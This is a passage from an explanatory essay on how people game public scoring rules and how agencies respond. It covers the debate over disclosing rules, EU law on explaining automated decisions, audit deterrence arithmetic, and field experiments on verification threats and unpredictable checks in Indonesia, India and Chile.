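The partial statement works because it is true but leaves a false possibility open. Some applicants who start between 3 and 4 will make the effort to reach 4 and get nothing for it, which a public agency would find hard to defend.

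The lender also has to know what applicants believe. Cohen and colleagues assume that all applicants start with the same beliefs, consider the true rule possible, and respond perfectly to what they learn. Finding the best statement is NP-hard if applicants' beliefs can take any form, even when the rule is a threshold on a single score.

In both of the paper's numerical examples, partial disclosure works better than full disclosure but no better than disclosing nothing. In one, publishing a threshold of 2 leads to correct decisions for 55% of people, while saying that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2 leads to correct decisions for everyone. But people in the example already believed that the threshold was one of those two numbers, so they learned nothing new from the statement.

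### Whose interests secrecy serves

These models assume that the decision-maker wants to make correct decisions. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, question this. They treat an agency as acting on the public's behalf while having interests of its own, which economists call a principal-agent problem. An agency may hide a rule to prevent gaming, or because the rule is biased or badly made. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, so Cofone and Strandburg argue that courts and regulators should not take claims about gaming at face value.

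They list four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure can seriously increase gaming:

- the rule relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the agency really wants to know;
- the disclosure concerns features that people can change;
- changing them costs a person less than she gains;
- the change improves her score without making her more eligible or showing more accurately that she is.

A lot of information fails at least one of these conditions. Applicants can't change a model's purpose, type or training data, or their own age or past convictions. New York City doesn't tell parents how its school admissions lottery works, partly because officials worry about gaming, although no family can change the random number it receives.

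Accurate rules also tend to be hard to game. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. It could look for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, or for anyone who has ever volunteered for ten hours. Few people without that devotion would volunteer for five years just to get the job, so the stricter test is more accurate and safer to publish. Some accurate rules are still easy to game. Police may be able to identify a gang's members by watching who enters its hideout, but the gang can move if it finds out.

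Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming hardly matters if a rule is very inaccurate, because a person who changes her features may be correcting a wrong refusal. This is less convincing, because the people who find it easiest to change their features may not be the ones the rule wrongly refused. In Colombia, for example, whose scores fell probably depended more on political usefulness than on need.

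They also propose using a rule's errors to decide when an agency must explain itself. If the errors fall mainly on one social group, the agency should have to justify this or disclose more. An agency's claim that it needs secrecy to keep ineligible people out is also less believable if it already gives benefits to many of them and seems untroubled by this. But agencies often don't know their error rates. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, had no programme of random checks on advances, so outsiders would struggle to apply this test to its model.

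Cofone and Strandburg accept that keeping the rule secret is sometimes best, because a fair and accurate rule that nobody could game would be too difficult or expensive to build. The agency could then publish the parts that people can't game and show the rest to an oversight body.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An organisation therefore can't always avoid having to provide this information by leaving the final decision to someone else.

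On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the information must include. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complicated formula would not.

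That kind of explanation would also help someone who wanted to game the score, perhaps more than the source code would. The court did allow for secrets, although the case concerned trade secrets rather than gaming. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests in each case. A national law can't require that trade secrets always come first.

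Public agencies may have more freedom to refuse an explanation, because EU law lets member states restrict the right to one for important public purposes, including taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

In 2020, the District Court of The Hague considered the gaming argument in a case about SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour in response. It also didn't give the judges enough information to verify how the system worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. It did not order the state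 to publish the model.

### What a refusal should have to prove

The Dutch and Colombian governments both argued that people might respond to the information, which is true of almost any scoring rule. An agency should have to make a more specific case for secrecy, if necessary in private to a court or an oversight body. It should identify the features that people would change, estimate how much effort or money the changes would take and what people would gain, and explain why the changes would be gaming and not improvement.

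Agencies can sometimes estimate how much accuracy they would lose by disclosing a scoring rule. Björkegren and colleagues point out that their method lets a policymaker estimate an upper limit on this loss before publishing the rule. The estimate would require a trial that pays people to change their features, and it would depend on the model of their behaviour. But it would give a court more specific evidence than a general warning about fraud.

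The agency should also show that secrecy would keep the rule from the people likely to misuse it. If municipal staff have the formula, hiding it from applicants and journalists does little to stop corrupt officials and makes them harder to catch. If the main risk is that households will give false answers, the agency should explain why checking the answers wouldn't work as well as secrecy.

Even when an agency is justified in keeping a scoring rule secret, it should withhold only the parts that need protection. Households in Colombia had heard the Sisbén questions in their own interviews, so they would have learned less from a list of the questions that counted than from the weight of each answer. An agency should also test whether it needs the features that are easiest to game. If New Mexico's confidential fraud model were nearly as accurate without the time and day of a claim, the state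 could drop those features and disclose more of the rest.

Explaining a decision afterwards to the person it affects reveals less than publishing the whole rule in advance, and that person may need the explanation to challenge a mistake. Refused applicants could still compare explanations and work out much of the rule. But an agency that withholds all explanations for this reason should also have to show that people couldn't discover the rule by trial and error, as the Kenyan swindler did with his 30 SIM cards.

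## Audits and unpredictable checks

An agency that keeps its rule secret makes it harder for people to work out which lie would pay. An agency that checks claims makes lying pay less, even if everyone knows the rule. Suppose a false claim gains B, the agency audits a share q of all claims, and anyone it catches loses B and pays a fine F. On average, a liar gains

(1 − q)B − qF,

which falls to zero when

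q = B / (B + F).

If B is 1,000 and the fine is also 1,000, the agency has to audit half of all claims. A fine of 4,000 lowers this to a fifth. With no fine, the agency would have to audit everyone, because a liar would risk only money she wasn't entitled to.

The formula holds only if every audit of a false claim detects the lie and the agency gets its money back. If audits detect only half of the false claims they check, the agency needs twice as many audits. If the money is gone by the time of the audit, a liar loses only the fine, and q has to reach B/F. The agency would then have to audit every claim if the fine is 1,000, or a quarter of claims if it is 4,000.

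A higher fine can't deter people who don't know they have made a mistake, even if it lets the agency spend less on audits. In the table's hypothetical example, 100 claimants make honest mistakes worth 1,000 each, auditors treat these mistakes as fraud, and the agency audits just enough claims to deter liars.

| Fine | Share of claims the agency audits | Mistaken claimants who pay the fine | Total they pay |
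|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 50,000 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 20 | 80,000 |
| 99,000 | 1% | 1 | 99,000 |

As the fine rises, the total paid in fines goes up and fewer people pay it. A fine of 99,000 could ruin a family, and fear of it could stop eligible people from claiming.

Large fines also fail when claimants are poor. If a man can pay at most 500, a fine of 4,000 deters him no more than a fine of 500, and the agency would have to audit two-thirds of claims from people like him to deter them. If he has also spent the benefit and can't repay it, he loses only 500 for a gain of 1,000, so he would profit from lying even if the agency audited every claim.

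### Which claims to audit

Agencies can rarely audit as many claims as they would like. Some benefits go to everyone whose score passes a threshold, where the score combines facts the agency already knows with facts people report about themselves. For these benefits, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) prove in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* that the best policy is to audit uniformly at random among the people above the threshold who could have got there by lying.

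Suppose 1,000 claims fit that description, the agency can carry out 200 audits, and the fine is 4,000. If it picks claims at random, each has a 20% chance of an audit, and lying gains nothing on average. If it uses all 200 audits on the 400 claims with the highest risk scores, a liar in that group expects to lose 1,500. But a liar whose story puts her among the other 600 keeps the full 1,000, so anyone who understands the system will tell that story. Auditing the 400 at a rate above 20% adds no useful deterrence, because lying was already unprofitable at that rate.

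There are two obvious exceptions. The agency shouldn't audit someone whose official records alone put her above the threshold, and it should always audit a report that can't be true, such as thirty years of work from a 20-year-old. Estornell and colleagues show that when the agency gives a fixed number of places to the highest scorers, as in housing for homeless people, auditing the winners uniformly is only approximately optimal.

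This conflicts with the usual practice of auditing the highest risk scores, partly because the two policies have different aims. Estornell and colleagues minimise the most anyone could gain by lying, without counting how many lies the agency catches. Auditing by a good risk score will catch more lies as long as people keep telling the same ones.

The conflict also depends on what people know, because targeting weakens deterrence only once they learn which claims the agency does not audit. Claimants who have no idea what raises their risk score can reasonably assume they face the average audit rate of 20%.

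### Choosing the scoring rule and the audits together

Most models of strategic classification leave audits out, so a decision-maker can protect herself only by changing the scoring rule. The robust rule in the Kenyan experiment, for example, put less weight on text messages. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) proposes a model in which a firm chooses both a scoring rule and an audit policy. The firm sets the penalty and, for each feature that people can fake, the probability of detection.

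In their example, a loan applicant falls just short of the threshold. A loan is worth 1 to her and getting caught faking is worth −1, so getting caught leaves her 2 worse off than faking successfully. She can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake her income for 0.3 or fake her assets for 0.2. The table adds the expected loss from detection to each of these costs.

| How she qualifies | Total cost if 5% of fakes are detected | Total cost if 40% are detected |
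|---|---|---|
| Earns the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fakes her income | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fakes her assets | 0.3 | 1.0 |

She fakes her assets in the first case and earns the credential in the second. A detection rate of 20% would be just enough to stop her from faking, since faking saves her 0.4 and detection costs her 2. The simple formula would require 50%, because it assumes that lying is free and that she has no honest way to qualify. A firm therefore needs fewer audits when people have an affordable honest way to qualify.

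The paper's main result is that the scoring rule affects the audit problem only through these savings from faking, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call gaming rents. If the firm gives more weight to reported assets, applicants can reach the threshold with a smaller lie, so the rent rises and the firm has to check assets more often. The firm can compare scoring rules by working out the rents under each one and finding the best audits for those rents. It may be able to keep an informative feature that it would otherwise have dropped for being easy to fake.

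The case for uniform audits depends on Estornell and colleagues' assumption that lying takes no effort and every lie is equally valuable. When some lies are more tempting than others, a decision-maker should check those more often. But a fraud score doesn't show which lies are most tempting if its labels come mainly from lies that officials already know how to catch.

Once the chance of detection is high enough to deter gaming, further audits can only flag honest people by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the harshest penalty it is allowed and few checks. A planner who counts that harm, and assumes that it grows faster than the penalty, will choose a milder penalty and more checks. In their model, if gaming becomes more tempting, the planner should add checks and leave the penalty unchanged.

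The paper has no field data. Its simulations relax some assumptions, for example by letting the chance of detection depend on the size of the lie, but they still assume that people know the audit policy and respond to it optimally.

### A threat of verification in Indonesia

Prima, Feeny and colleagues (2020), in *Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting*, tested whether people respond to the prospect of a check. Indonesia had begun a pilot in which households could apply for benefits by listing their own assets, and the government could do little to verify the lists. The researchers recruited 599 current and potential claimants in 26 villages and gave each an envelope of cards picturing assets such as a motorcycle, a goat or a refrigerator. Participants had to list their cards on a form like the government's. In each session of about 23 people, whoever listed the fewest assets won 500,000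 rupiah (about US$35), and everyone else got 20,000.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the form. One had no extra text, and another asked people to sign a pledge that they had filled in the form honestly. A third warned that staff would check two desks in ten and that anyone who misreported would lose the 20,000 rupiah fee. The fourth included both the pledge and the warning.

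| Version of the form | Participants who left out at least one asset |
|---|---|
| No extra text | 28% |
| Honesty pledge | 26% |
| Threat of verification | 20% |
| Pledge and threat | 25% |

Prima and colleagues conclude that the threat reduced under-reporting and the pledge did not. The evidence that the threat worked is moderately strong. In a simple test, the differences between the four percentages were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). But people who saw only the threat left out 40% fewer assets on average than those who saw no extra text, and they were less than half as likely to leave out at least half of their assets. The groups' rates of this extreme under-reporting did differ significantly (p = 0.007). The percentages may also understate the threat's effect, because men cheated almost twice as often as women and made up about 30% of the threat group but only 14% of the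 group with no extra text.

The threatened penalty, a one-in-five chance of losing 20,000 rupiah, cost only 4,000 on average. A lie that raised someone's chance of the prize by two percentage points was worth about twice that, so by the deterrence formula the threat should have made little difference. Yet most people were honest even without it, and a small threat may have been enough to keep some of the others honest. The words seem to have mattered more than the money at stake, as with the warnings to New Mexico's claimants. But the participants were handling cards, and they might lie more or less readily about a real motorcycle when years of benefits depended on it. Some may also have left out assets through carelessness, though this should have affected all four groups.

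### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in India

Prima and colleagues' participants had no time to learn where the checks would fall, whereas drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had weeks. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes the researchers' work with the state police on a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011, in an area where such checks had been extremely rare. Each police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold checkpoints only at the top-ranked place and 72 to rotate among all three on random days. Another 76 stations served as controls. The campaign lasted one to three months, with one to three evening checkpoints planned per week, though the police held only about 63% of them.

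Night-time accidents fell by about 17% and deaths by about 25% across all the stations with checkpoints, during the campaign and the 90 days after it. (The paper's abstract attributes these effects to rotating checkpoints, but its analysis reports them as the average for both kinds.) Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two strategies is significant for accidents but not for deaths.

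Drivers appear to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Each week, police at those checkpoints caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers a night than the week before. The average across all stations was 1.3 a night. At rotating checkpoints, the number hardly changed. Many drivers had probably just taken another road to avoid the fixed checkpoints, so police who looked only at catches could mistake the decline for a drop in drunk driving.

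The drunk drivers didn't all move to the next most convenient road, though. After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint at each station's second-best place. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there in areas with rotating checkpoints than in control areas. In areas with fixed checkpoints, they caught 32% fewer (an imprecise estimate), even though they had never checked that road before. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on the main road expected others on the second road and felt safer trying the third.

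The researchers fitted a model of learning to these results and used it to find the best way to hold 20 checkpoints in 120 days.

| What drivers expect | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints at the best place | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crackdown of about three days, as the model estimates they did | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| The campaign that the police really plan | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

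In the second case, drivers know from experience how the police work. When they meet one checkpoint, they infer that a campaign is under way and that the other roads are risky too, so only a tenth of the checkpoints need to be on those roads. If the other roads had none, drivers would know that and switch to them. These percentages come from simulations, and the model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint is very imprecise. But the results suggest that the best amount of randomness depends on what people already believe.

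Both strategies used a police chief's ranking, which is a kind of forecast. The experiment is therefore evidence for rotating checks among several high-risk places, but not for choosing places without regard to risk.

### Inspections of fish vendors in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September, when it reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied how street vendors responded when the government enforced the ban in 2015. Vendors travel in groups between markets on set days of the week, and the researchers randomised inspections across 106 of these circuits. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a predictable schedule and 44 on days that varied from week to week. The remaining 23 had no assigned inspections. The fine was US$200, about two weeks' earnings, and vendors also lost the fish. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent people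 trained to pose as customers and try to buy hake.

Unpredictable inspections made stalls 19 percentage points less likely to sell hake than stalls in circuits with neither enforcement nor a public information campaign. Predictable inspections reduced the likelihood by only 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two schedules is statistically significant (p = 0.04). Vendors were also more likely to sell hake in markets and on weekdays where they hadn't met an inspector. This evidence is weaker because officials chose which market in each circuit to inspect.

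The researchers also varied how often inspectors came. Weekly visits reduced the likelihood of hake sales by 16 percentage points and twice-weekly visits by 7, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't establish that fewer inspections work better. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that frequent visits backfired because they gave vendors more chances to learn how to avoid fines. Some vendors learned to hide their hake behind the stall, and others to put it on ice and claim they had caught it in August, which inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits did one or the other.

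Concentrating inspections can work better than spreading them evenly, even in theory. Suppose inspectors have to visit a market on 20% of days to make selling hake unprofitable, but can manage an average of only 10% across two markets. If they divide their visits equally, they deter no one. If they make all their visits to one market, they can stop sales there, though vendors will go on selling in the other. In Estornell and colleagues' model, people could switch to any lie they liked, so leaving one lie unaudited made auditing the others useless. A vendor who already sells in both markets can't make up for losing one so easily.

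The government also tried to reduce what vendors could gain by telling consumers about the ban with letters, flyers and posters. This alone made stalls about 13 percentage points less likely to sell hake, although the estimate is only borderline significant. Vendors in these areas didn't hide or ice their fish. In the deterrence formula, such a campaign lowers B, so the same inspections deter more vendors.

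### How many checks to leave to chance

In both countries, checks worked better when people couldn't predict them. A forecast can make checks predictable, especially if it picks the same places every week, as the crime forecasts in Los Angeles mostly did. An agency can avoid this by using the forecast to set the odds of a check instead of to choose the exact targets.

Choosing some audits at random means the agency finds fewer false claims. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and can audit 1,000. Of the 1,000 claims with the highest risk scores, 10% are false, compared with 2% of the rest. If the agency audits only the high-scoring claims, it finds 100 false ones. If it picks all its audits at random, it finds about 28. If it audits 800 of the high-scoring claims and picks the other 200 audits at random from all the remaining claims, it finds about 84.

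In exchange for missing those 16 cases, the agency gets data on people it would otherwise never have checked. Finding four false claims in 200 random audits gives a rough estimate of the rate of false claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%. After ten such rounds, the interval would narrow to about 1.6% to 2.9% if the true rate stayed the same. The agency could then see whether fraud was growing among people with low risk scores. Random audits reveal what the scores miss, unlike a holdout, which shows what happens to people when nobody acts on their scores.

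The 200 random audits do much less to deter fraud. They cover only about 2% of the remaining claims, so by the formula the fine would have to be about 45,000 to make a false claim worth 1,000 unprofitable. An agency that wants random checks to deter fraud as well as provide data needs many more of them, or has to rely on people overestimating the risk. The Indonesian results suggest it could help to warn people plainly that any claim may be checked. The warning should be true, because people who are never checked will eventually stop believing it.

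The agency can also let the chance of an audit rise with the risk score, as long as every claim has some chance and staff record that chance. When staff estimate the overall fraud rate or retrain the model, they weight each audit result by one divided by the claim's chance of an audit. A claim with an 80% chance counts as 1.25 claims, and one with a 2% chance counts as 50. This corrects for the targeting, though a few heavily weighted claims can make the estimates unstable.

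Random patrols provide poorer data than random audits, because an officer who sees no burglary can't be sure that none took place. Roadside tests are more like audits. On most nights in Rajasthan, officers chose which drivers to stop, so the number they caught couldn't measure how common drunk driving was. At the last checkpoint, their instructions were to stop vehicles at random or at a fixed interval, such as every tenth vehicle, and about 2.3% of the drivers they stopped were drunk.
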